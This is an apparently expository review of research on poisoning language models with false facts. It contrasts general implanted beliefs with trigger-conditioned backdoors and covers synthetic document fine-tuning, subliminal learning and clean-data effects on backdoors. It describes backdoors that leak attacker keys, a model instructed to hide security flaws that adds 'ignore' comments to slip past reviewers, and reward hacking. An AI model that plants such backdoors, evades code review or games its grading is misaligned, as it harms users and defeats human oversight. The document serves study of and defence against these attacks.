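# Fine-tuning on false facts: general change of belief or conditional backdoor

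## What separates a backdoor from an implanted false belief

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first pre-train it on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and this gives the model most of its factual knowledge. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task, a subject or a manner of answering. Others who obtain the finished model can fine-tune it again for their own purposes. Each round changes how the model computes its output, so it can alter what the model states as fact as well as how it phrases an answer.

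Poisoning means putting chosen examples into a model's training data to change its behaviour. The word comes from computer security, where definitions assume an attacker. For example, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples. The technique works the same way whatever the motive, and researchers also use it on their own models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did so in *Believe It or Not* to find out how deeply a model can take up a false claim. Some authors also count tampering with the training procedure as poisoning. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call that model poisoning and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that work through the examples alone. The comparison between backdoors and beliefs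 concerns data poisoning.

A poisoned model has a backdoor if it states a falsehood only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or format, and behaves normally otherwise. It has an implanted false belief if it states the falsehood in answer to ordinary questions about the topic, without a trigger. "Belief" here means consistent behaviour, whether or not the model has any inner conviction.

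### The same falsehood in two models

A false claim about baking shows the difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the usual oven temperature for a cake is 450°F, when it is actually 350°F, by fine-tuning models on generated documents that treat the higher figure as standard. They then tested for the belief without any special phrase in the prompt. In some indirect tests, they asked for the code of a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes would not be expected to use the wrong temperature in these answers.

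In a hypothetical example, a trainer fine-tunes a second model on questions about baking. When a question contains the meaningless phrase "copper lantern nine", the training answer gives 450°F; otherwise it gives 350°F. If the training works as intended, a home baker who asks for a recipe gets good advice, and only someone who types the phrase gets a temperature that would burn the cake.

Real backdoors of this kind exist, though usually with a more harmful payload than a bad recipe. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 coding questions and answers. They replaced one fifth of them with copies of a single request for encryption code, paired with an answer containing a secret key chosen by the attacker, and fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on the mixture. In the best configurations, the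 model reproduced a 100-character key in full when it received the exact request. It produced no part of the key on other coding prompts. In one published example, the researchers asked for the same encryption code in slightly different words, and the model wrote some muddled code of its own, without the key. The subject of encryption alone therefore did not trigger the backdoor, but one reworded prompt is too little evidence to tell how close the wording has to be.

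### Measuring the two outcomes

Three probabilities make the comparison exact. Take a question to which the trained-in falsehood is a possible answer, and let

- b be the probability that the original model, before the poisoned fine-tuning, gives the false answer;
- p be the probability that the trained model gives it on the plain question;
- p_t be the probability that the trained model gives it on the same question with the trigger added.

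Override is then p − b, and the trigger effect is p_t − p, with both differences averaged over a stated set of questions. Override measures how far training has moved the model's answers when the trigger is absent, and the trigger effect measures how much further the trigger moves them. The two add up to p_t − b, the total change on triggered questions, so override is the general part of that change and the trigger effect is the conditional part.

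The following values are invented for illustration:

| Model | b | p | p_t | Override (p − b) | Trigger effect (p_t − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure backdoor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Pure implanted belief | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Backdoor that leaks | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

All three models have the same p_t. This matters because p_t is what most attack papers report first, under the name attack success rate: the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average,

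ASR = (1/N) Σ F(y, M(x)),

where the sum runs over N test prompts x to which the attacker has applied the trigger, M(x) is the poisoned model's output, y is the label attached to the prompt, and F is a success function that returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. (F can also take values in between, for goals such as "make the output insulting" that come in degrees.) For the cake models, F returns 1 whenever the answer is 450°F. A success rate of 95% is therefore compatible with a perfect backdoor, with a belief that needs no trigger, and with anything between them.

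The usual companion figure is clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test prompts that the model answers correctly. A model with an implanted belief gets plain questions about cakes wrong, so clean accuracy can distinguish it from a backdoored model, but only when the untriggered questions are about the poisoned topic. If a general test of 1,000 questions contains five about oven temperatures, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The corresponding figure for beliefs is the belief rate, the share of answers that agree with the false claim. Measured on untriggered questions about the topic, it estimates p.

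The baseline b is low for the cake claim, since few models recommend 450°F to begin with, but it can be high for other claims. Slocum and colleagues also implanted false claims about events after the model's training data ended, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The original model already sided with such claims at a high rate, because the true events were surprising and the false versions sounded more likely. We can learn little about the training from a high p on these claims until we subtract b. On open-ended questions about these events, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time. The researchers scored only the answers they got, which is reasonable, but it means that b and p came from somewhat different sets of responses, so the difference between them is less precise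 than it looks.

The notation also requires a trigger that means nothing to the original model, as is plausibly true of "Copper lantern nine". A trigger that hints at the false answer would sway an unpoisoned model too, so a careful experiment would then need a fourth number, the original model's rate on triggered questions. This control is essential in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to take up whatever false fact a tagged block at the start of the prompt contained, and compared the result with simply prompting the original model. The fine-tuned model did better, though its belief gave way when a conversation partner pushed back. A belief that depends on such a tag lies between a backdoor and a general change of belief.

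An average p of 0.5 could come from a model that wavers on every question about cakes, or from one that always says 450°F when asked for a recipe and never when asked to check one. The second model has a conditional belief, a false claim that it asserts in some contexts and not in others. A single number for override doesn't distinguish the two models, so it is better to report the differences separately for each kind of question.

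### Where implanted beliefs fit in the taxonomy of poisoning

Security researchers divided data poisoning into three classes long before the experiments that fine-tuned models on generated documents about cakes. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains the classes with a program that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of parrots. An indiscriminate attack makes the program worse at everything, for instance by swapping the labels on many training pictures. A targeted attack leaves it accurate on nearly all pictures but makes it label one particular dog as a parrot. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on some training pictures and labels them all "parrot", so the program learns to call anything with a yellow sticker a parrot. NIST uses the same three classes but calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning".

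An implanted belief does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is too narrow for an indiscriminate attack, since the model can remain good at algebra. It is too broad for a targeted attack as Cinà and colleagues define it, because it affects every question about cake temperatures, including ones the trainer never thought of. It also lacks the trigger that a backdoor needs. The closest relative in NIST's taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, a variant of the targeted attack in which the attacker targets a group of inputs that share features, and the effect generalises to the rest of the group. Questions about baking cakes are such a group.

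The older literature also offers a distinction based on what the attacker has to control. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, divide attacks into those that need access only to the training data and those that also need access to the inputs after deployment. Backdoors belong to the second group because somebody has to present the trigger, and NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. An implanted belief belongs to the first group because, once training is done, every user who asks about cakes will get the wrong answer without the attacker doing anything more. This difference affects who is at risk, since a backdoor mostly serves someone who knows the trigger (or can get it into another person's prompt), while an implanted belief reaches the general public.

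Fendley and colleagues come closest to a formal description that covers both backdoors and implanted beliefs. In their scheme, an attacker chooses a set of inputs to poison, which may be defined by concept, such as all texts that discuss politics. The attacker also chooses a trigger function that modifies the input. This may be the identity function, which leaves the input unchanged. An implanted belief is then a poisoning attack with a set of inputs defined by topic and an identity trigger at test time. Because this trigger doesn't change the question, p_t equals p and the trigger effect is zero by definition.

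The meaning of "targeted" varies between these works. Cinà and colleagues use it to refer to the input that the attacker wants misjudged. Lin and colleagues call their backdoor a variant of targeted poisoning because the attacker wants one specific output. NIST's chapter on generative AI uses "targeted" for attacks on particular user queries and gives the example of a model that fails on queries containing a trigger word, which most other authors would call a backdoor. Readers can determine which outcome an experiment produced from the values of b, p and p_t, but not from the labels alone.

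### Is the topic itself a trigger?

One objection to this distinction is that every implanted belief is a backdoor with a common word as its trigger. The model that recommends 450°F for cakes behaves normally when asked about tax law or French verbs and misbehaves only when cakes come up, so the word "cake" could be called its trigger.

The arithmetic gives the objection some support. Suppose one in 10,000 questions put to a chatbot is about the temperature for baking a cake. The implanted belief from the table then has an override of about 0.0001 averaged over all questions, which nobody would notice, and bringing up cakes raises the rate of the false answer to 0.95. By this measure the model looks like a textbook backdoor, and it even meets the condition in NIST's glossary that a trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment". But the same model has an override of 0.93 averaged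 over questions about cakes. The two figures differ only because a different set of questions counts as ordinary in each calculation.

So the answer depends on that set, which has to be fixed before the measurement. A good reason to prefer the narrower set is that adding or removing a trigger doesn't change the correct answer to a question. A sponge cake needs the same oven temperature whether or not the question includes "copper lantern nine", but removing the cake leaves no question to which 450°F would be a wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to let the topic define the set of questions and to look for triggers among the features that vary within it, such as wording, format, language or an odd phrase. Lin and colleagues' reworded prompt is a small test of this kind. It kept the task but changed the wording, and the malicious key disappeared.

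This convention is enough for a false claim about the topic itself, but not for a model that does something unrelated whenever a topic appears, such as writing insecure code for any customer in a certain industry. In that case, the topic can be a trigger in the full sense. The convention also leaves open how wide the set of prompts should be. If the set contains only quiz questions that closely resemble the training documents, p will overstate how widely the model applies the implanted belief. Ordinary questions about cakes should include the recipe, the oven code and the bakery budget, in any phrasing a user might naturally choose. Prompts that warn the model that its training was false test how well a belief stands up to pressure, so their results should stay out of the average for everyday use.

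### The claim to be tested

With these definitions, an experiment can contradict the claim that training on false facts generally overrides what a model knows. If the claim is right, then after fine-tuning on material that presents a falsehood as true, without a planted trigger, p − b will be large across ordinary questions about the topic, and no incidental feature of the prompt will change the answer much. The claim can hold even if the model retains the true answer. After Slocum and colleagues implanted the false cake temperature in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, the model noted in one published transcript that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F, which counts as override under the behavioural definition.

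The claim would be wrong if p stayed close to b for most false facts, or if the false answer usually appeared only in prompts that resembled the training material. It would need narrowing if these failures were confined to a recognisable class of facts or contexts. One such class may be claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues report that these took hold much less firmly than claims that were merely false.

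## How fine-tuning on false documents changes a model's answers

Most of the evidence that false training material can override a model's knowledge comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A trainer generates thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then fine-tunes the model on them as if they were ordinary text from the internet. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) set out the method. Slocum and colleagues refined it that October and tested how far the implanted beliefs extend. The two teams share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be. An Alignment Forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, replicates some of the earlier results. It also argues that measurement is the core problem in this research, because language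 models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that are easy to check.

### Writing the documents

The process begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One of Slocum and colleagues' false claims is that stock-market traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Their description includes a researcher who discovered the effect in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. This detail makes the claim more believable. It also settles questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

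A language model then turns the description into documents. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model first lists the key facts in the description. For each fact, it suggests types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It then writes several full documents for each idea, and finally criticises and rewrites every document.

The rewriting step strengthens the implanted beliefs, but less than Wang and colleagues initially reported. They first described the effect as large, then in June 2025 found a bug that had kept the description of the false world from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting brought a more modest benefit.

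The mistake suggested that consistency is what matters, and Slocum and colleagues tested this by improving poor documents one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents matched the description more closely or stated the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference, so belief in a false claim doesn't seem to depend on a reputable source.

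### Training on them

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim. At about 500 tokens per document (a token is a word or part of a word), each claim required about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Models trained on the false documents alone tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions, so they added 40,000 ordinary web pages from a public collection called C4 and put a fixed tag at the start of each false document.

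The training objective is the one that developers use in pre-training. The model predicts each token x_t of a document from the tokens before it, and training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the document. These documents look like web text, whereas a chatbot's users ask questions and set tasks, so any effect on the model's replies has to carry over from one format to another.

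For open models such as Meta's Llama, both teams mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

in its place. B is a matrix with only r columns, A is a matrix with only r rows, α is a fixed scaling factor, and training adjusts only A and B. Both teams usually set r, the rank, to 64. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has about 67 million entries, but at this rank A and B together have only about one million. Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank of 1 produced strong beliefs if they trained for ten passes over the documents, although a single pass worked much less well. Implanting a falsehood therefore doesn't require many adjustable parameters, provided the training lasts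 long enough.

Changing a model's answers may not require 40,000 documents either. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number, false answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in the least plausible ones kept rising with more documents. Repeating documents could replace some of the variety, but only for plausible claims. One claim that was harder to instill was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. With the total amount of training held constant, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the belief rate for this claim from 80% to 50%.

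### From repeating a claim to using it

Slocum and colleagues' main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They sorted the claims into four classes according to how hard they expected them to be to implant:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia's supposed withdrawal from its BRICS application;
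- earlier events that are false but conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, or, in Slocum and colleagues' shorter summary of the work, children dreaming in black and white;
- egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

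The fine-tuned model was compared with a copy that had not been fine-tuned but was given the false claim in its system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as matching the false claim or the truth.

| Test | What the model has to do | After SDF | With a system prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Complete a practical job in which the claim matters, such as programming a smart oven | Uses the claim at a high rate, except for egregious claims | Much the same |
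| Causal implication | Answer a question about a consequence of the claim, which the question never mentions | Applies the claim | Applies the claim |
| Fermi estimate | Make a rough calculation whose result depends on the claim | Applies the claim | Applies the claim |
| Warning | Answer from first principles after a warning that it has just learned something false | Belief falls slightly | Belief falls substantially |
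| Critique | Find what is false in a text that asserts the claim | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible claims | Belief falls substantially |
| Debate | Defend its view for four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet | Keeps most beliefs and often argues back | Often gives up the claim |

The transcripts show what using a claim involves. When the researchers asked the model with the Fibonacci belief to repair a trading algorithm, it built the false theory into its plan and cited the invented 2018 research. When they asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, it said yes, partly because of the 14 million trades and the hedge fund's 23% improvement. These details come from the description of the false world, so some of the apparent reasoning may be recall of documents that happened to suit the question. The gravity claim is more interesting because it changed the model's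 estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The scoring can also make the false claims look more influential than they would be in use. The judge sometimes couldn't tell from an answer which version the model accepted, and the researchers left those answers out. Suppose 20 of 100 bakery budgets give no hint of an oven temperature, and 64 of the other 80 fit the false one. The belief rate is then 80%, but the falsehood has visibly affected only 64 of the 100 budgets. The rate is a sensible measure of what a model believes when its belief shows, but it is less useful for predicting how often the belief will affect someone's work.

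Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and tested whether longer reasoning would make the model stop believing them. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to imagine that it had anything from five seconds to a full working day, or to use an exact number of tokens, always with an instruction to look for contradictions. None of these instructions consistently lowered the belief rate, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. However, the tests stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because the model only repeated itself after that. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward a model for questioning firmly held beliefs. If so, a model trained to question them might behave differently.

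In an especially clear case of a false answer displacing a true one, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on incorrect information about dangerous subjects, including how to make ricin and Molotov cocktails. They then tried to extract the real instructions with a 400-example jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The model complied but almost always gave the false version, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe that called for orange juice and baking soda. This is good evidence that false information can override true information even in a context very different from the training documents, but it doesn't prove that training erased the true information.

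The same team tried to correct the model by describing the true facts in the system prompt. The model switched to the true answer on multiple-choice questions that also offered the false one, but its answers to open-ended questions changed much less. Further fine-tuning on unrelated transcripts of mathematical reasoning didn't weaken the implanted claims.

### Prompting and direct editing

As a baseline for their comparison, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each claim, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. Wang and colleagues used a simpler prompt containing only the description of the false world. It worked as well as SDF or better for plausible claims, but much worse for implausible ones. A likely explanation is that a prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so the model still has the pre-training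 knowledge that contradicts the prompt and can use it when asked to check the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also tried editing the weights directly with AlphaEdit, which treats part of the model as a store of associations. It takes the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and links it to a new object, so that 350°F becomes 450°F. The edited model performed poorly on almost everything. It often learned only one aspect of a claim. When asked to repair the trading algorithm, for instance, it proposed an alert system that used Fibonacci levels as one ordinary technical indicator among several and left out the supposed psychology of traders.

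AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage, though, because its developers designed it for changes that fit in one sentence. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into many such sentences. Short sentences lost the context that connected them. For example, an edit stating that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% doesn't specify which amendment. Longer sentences kept the context but made the representation that the method edits less distinct. Writing more versions of each sentence didn't consistently improve the results. The results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but they are weaker evidence about how well it changes an isolated fact.

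### Why variety matters

The two teams seem at first to disagree about whether SDF needs varied documents. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a million tokens of documents and another on a million tokens of paraphrases of the false description. They showed each model the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely to be correct. The two models chose the false description about equally often.

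Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. The least varied texts were paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, which is consistent with the earlier result. But it made a large difference to whether the model used the claim in other contexts, an advantage that direct questions alone can't detect.

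The researchers' explanation is that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. The training objective makes this plausible. A model can learn to predict 40,000 paraphrases of a passage about cakes by learning that passage well. If the documents include an oven manual, a safety notice and a bakery's accounts, the model has to predict the consequences of a 450°F oven in many different contexts, and later questions are more likely to resemble one of them. This remains an interpretation, because the experiment measured the benefit of variety but not what happened inside the model.

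### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

SDF usually works, and implausible claims are the main exception. Both teams used it to teach a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and both models then applied the false law when solving physics problems. But Wang and colleagues' model identified the true law when it was shown descriptions of both side by side, and Slocum and colleagues' model identified the false law as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it. In the notation of the previous section, p is high for physics problems and low for requests to evaluate the law, even though neither team planted a trigger.

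The claim about ignored code comments is a similar case. Wang and colleagues gave a model a system prompt telling it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. After they implanted the belief that reviewers skip code following an "ignore" comment, the model sometimes added such comments to its code. Yet it almost never accepted the claim when it saw the true and false descriptions together. A falsehood can therefore influence what a model does even if the model rejects it on inspection. (Stating the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so this behaviour didn't depend on SDF.)

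The categories only roughly predict which claims a model will adopt. For example, Wang and colleagues put the cake temperature in their "egregiously false" class, alongside the claim that the answer to a mathematical expression depends on where you are. Slocum and colleagues looked for a better predictor. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, worked rather poorly. The probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions worked better, accounting for around 60% of the variation between the 24 claims on most tests (r² near 0.6).

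That predictor is closely related to the baseline b, so the correlation indicates which false claims a model is likely to assert after SDF but doesn't measure how far SDF has moved the model. The most informative successes for studying override are those on claims that the original model would usually have rejected, such as the conceivable but false events that its training data contradicted.

Plausibility also affected how the model responded to warnings in the training data. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. In another version, they also listed the specific errors. The labels weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, so it evidently didn't apply that judgement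 while learning from them.

Larger models know more, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues found that they resist implausible claims better. Wang's team implanted egregious claims in three Claude models of increasing capability, and belief stayed roughly constant. Slocum's team tested a mixture of claims on open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and belief stayed level or rose with size. This trend is encouraging for anyone who wants to use SDF, but it may not continue, since all of these models are considerably weaker than the best ones of 2026.

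### When documents change opinions but not actions

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a much more limited effect. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This shifted the sentiment of the models' answers to questions directly about these subjects, but didn't change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

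The same researchers also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. This training had less effect on questions further from politics, but it still affected a downstream task that measured gender bias. They concluded that training on stated preferences affects actions more readily than implanting facts through documents does.

This result conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' findings less than it appears. In their downstream tasks, the implanted claim helps determine the output. For example, code for a smart oven needs a temperature, and a model that believes 450°F is correct has an obvious reason to use it. A belief that doctors diagnose too many illnesses doesn't determine the output of most tasks in the same way. A model can also learn unfavourable facts about factory farming without acquiring a preference for acting on them. Slocum and colleagues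 note that they studied isolated factual beliefs, and that many uses would require larger systems of belief or beliefs about values.

Their scoring may also explain part of the difference. It excludes ambiguous answers, and so drops cases where a belief has no visible effect. A study of overall change in behaviour would normally count those cases.

The ICML study's two experiments differed in subject and content as well as format, so they don't establish that conversations are a better training format than documents. A cleaner comparison would train models on the same claims in both formats and test them on the same tasks. For now, the evidence for override is strongest where a task depends on a specific fact. The evidence that false documents will change a model's general conduct is much weaker.

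### Changes of format, direction and language

Slocum and colleagues compared training formats for the same false claims. They adapted their pipeline to generate conversations in which an assistant's replies to a user supported the claim. Developers who train on conversations usually calculate the loss only on the assistant's words. Training this way produced weaker beliefs than training on documents. When the researchers also included the user's words in the loss, conversations worked as well as documents.

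OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only on the assistant's words, but it still produced strong beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used it to train the GPT-4.1 family on conversations and got some of their best results. Wang and colleagues had earlier worked around the restriction by putting a single meaningless word in the user's message and a whole document in the reply. This implanted beliefs more strongly than their usual method but damaged the model's general abilities more.

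These conversations contained long answers. In one published example, a user asks for reading on professional baking, and the assistant replies with several paragraphs about the chemistry of a 450°F oven and a list of supposed authorities. We therefore can't infer from these results how well a few hundred brief question-and-answer pairs would work. Slocum and colleagues found that plain explanatory text was less effective than documents, even with the same number of tokens. Together with the results on paraphrases, this suggests that brief pairs restating one fact would change direct answers more easily than the model's work on other tasks. The experiments with long conversations don't test this prediction.

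Language models are also prone to the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on sentences that run from A to B may be unable to get from B back to A. For example, it might learn to describe an invented composer when given her name, but fail to name her when given the description. AlphaEdit has a similar asymmetry because it links a subject to a new object, but not the object to the subject. Varied documents should help, because some will mention cakes before 450°F and others will mention a very hot oven before cakes. However, the tests described here don't score the two directions separately, so it is still unknown how well SDF avoids the reversal curse.

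Slocum and colleagues trained the model only on English documents, then translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The belief rate was the same as in English. Wang and colleagues also found roughly the same results when they translated their tests into several languages. An implanted belief therefore carries over to other languages, at least when someone asks about the claim directly. The translated questions don't show whether the model would also use the claim in practical tasks. In English, those tasks are where the difference between training on varied documents and training on paraphrases appeared.

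## Why some training data produces a conditional behaviour and some a general one

The false documents in the previous section mostly produced general beliefs, but training can also produce a backdoor. Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions about cake temperatures. Every question contains the phrase "copper lantern nine", and every answer is 450°F. The model could fit these examples perfectly by learning to answer 450°F only when a cake question contains the phrase, or by learning to give that answer to every cake question. These rules differ only for cake questions without the phrase, and the training data contain none.

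The topic and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them should produce the behaviour. The trainer can solve this by adding questions about cakes that lack the trigger phrase and have 350°F as the answer. These contrast examples resemble the poisoned ones but lack both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. A model that responds to the topic alone gets all of them wrong, so training favours the trigger. Without them, the outcome depends on which feature is easier for the model to use.

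### An image classifier that misreads digits

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied this problem by varying the clean examples that accompany a set of poisoned ones. Their simplest experiment used a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They first trained it to about 97% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images. These showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, and the label was always 7. The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. (Half of the unpoisoned images had a patch in the bottom left corner, so the network couldn't simply treat any white patch as the sign of a 7.)

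After the poisoning, the network classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also misclassified 83.5% of those without the patch. It had rarely made such mistakes before, so the poisoning raised the error rate on these unpatched digits by around 80 percentage points. The network had mostly associated the label with the digits themselves, even though every poisoned image contained the patch. The result on unpatched digits is the study's closest parallel to asking a poisoned model a plain question about the poisoned topic.

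Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 removed this general error. The network still classified nearly all patched images of those digits as 7, so the same 500 poisoned images now produced a backdoor.

The clean digits also extended the backdoor to digits that the researchers had never poisoned. Without the clean digits, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. With them, it classified 60.5% as 7, compared with at most 0.3% of the same digits without the patch. Because the number of training steps was fixed, adding the clean digits reduced the number of times the network trained on each poisoned image from 38 to about 8. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, which rules out the amount of clean data alone as the cause.

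Even the original 2,000 clean images affected the result. When the researchers left them out, the network read most digits as 7, with or without the patch. How widely the false label applied therefore depended on what the clean images ruled out:

| Clean images added to the 500 poisoned ones | What the network reads as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | Most digits, patched or not |
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 | Most digits from 0 to 4, patched or not |
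| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, and digits 0 to 4 | Nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4, and most other patched digits |

### Clean examples that bring out a backdoor

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with language models, the poisoned examples often seemed to have no effect until the researchers added clean ones. The clearest case involves subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through training data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only the responses that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words.

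A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A test that trained a model on the 5,000 lists alone would therefore have missed this effect.

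The extra training that comes with a larger dataset doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time, about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with all clean or all poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that mixture, so the height of the peak is less certain than the rise and fall.

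Other experiments show that the effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In one, the researchers trained models to name a bird when asked, using archaic names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) if the request came from Michael and names from the same book that are still in use if it came from James or Alice. They then asked the models general questions and had another language model judge whether the answers sounded like a 19th-century person's. Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples alone gave such answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for the other names stayed low.

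However, the judge was lenient. The researchers checked 220 of the answers it had counted, all from a different small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained archaic fragments. These fragments also appeared only for Michael, so the audit casts doubt on the size of the effect but not on its link to the name.

The researchers found a smaller effect with reward hacking, a more harmful behaviour in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task well. For example, it might fill a definition with keywords because the score depends on them. Some developers try to limit the damage from such training examples with inoculation prompting, which means requesting the bad behaviour during training. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the request and behave well without it.

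Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 reward-hacking examples with an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests), compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. They then replaced four fifths of the examples with the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. The misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, even though only 194 reward-hacking examples remained. Under the assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

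Each model's figure comes from the training stage where its rate under the inoculation prompt was highest, which inflates the numbers a little. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when measured the same way, which is too little to explain the increase. However, the backdoor is much weaker than the one for German.

### How similar the clean examples have to be

Removing the names from every example in the German experiment reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90%. Without the names, nothing in the prompt distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

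The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. In the bird experiment, the most effective clean examples gave modern names for the same species that had archaic names in the poisoned examples. Other bird names worked less well, and general instructions had almost no effect. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, lowered the rate from 33.6% to zero. Replacing only half of them lowered it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the answers to the instructions. Replacing some of the close contrast examples with unrelated data can therefore weaken a backdoor without removing it.

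The results for reward hacking were less clear-cut. The misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 6.7% without clean data, 6.0% with mathematical word problems as the clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca, and 15.7% with closely matched tasks. Some of Alpaca's general instructions may resemble the reward-hacking tasks closely enough to provide a little contrast.

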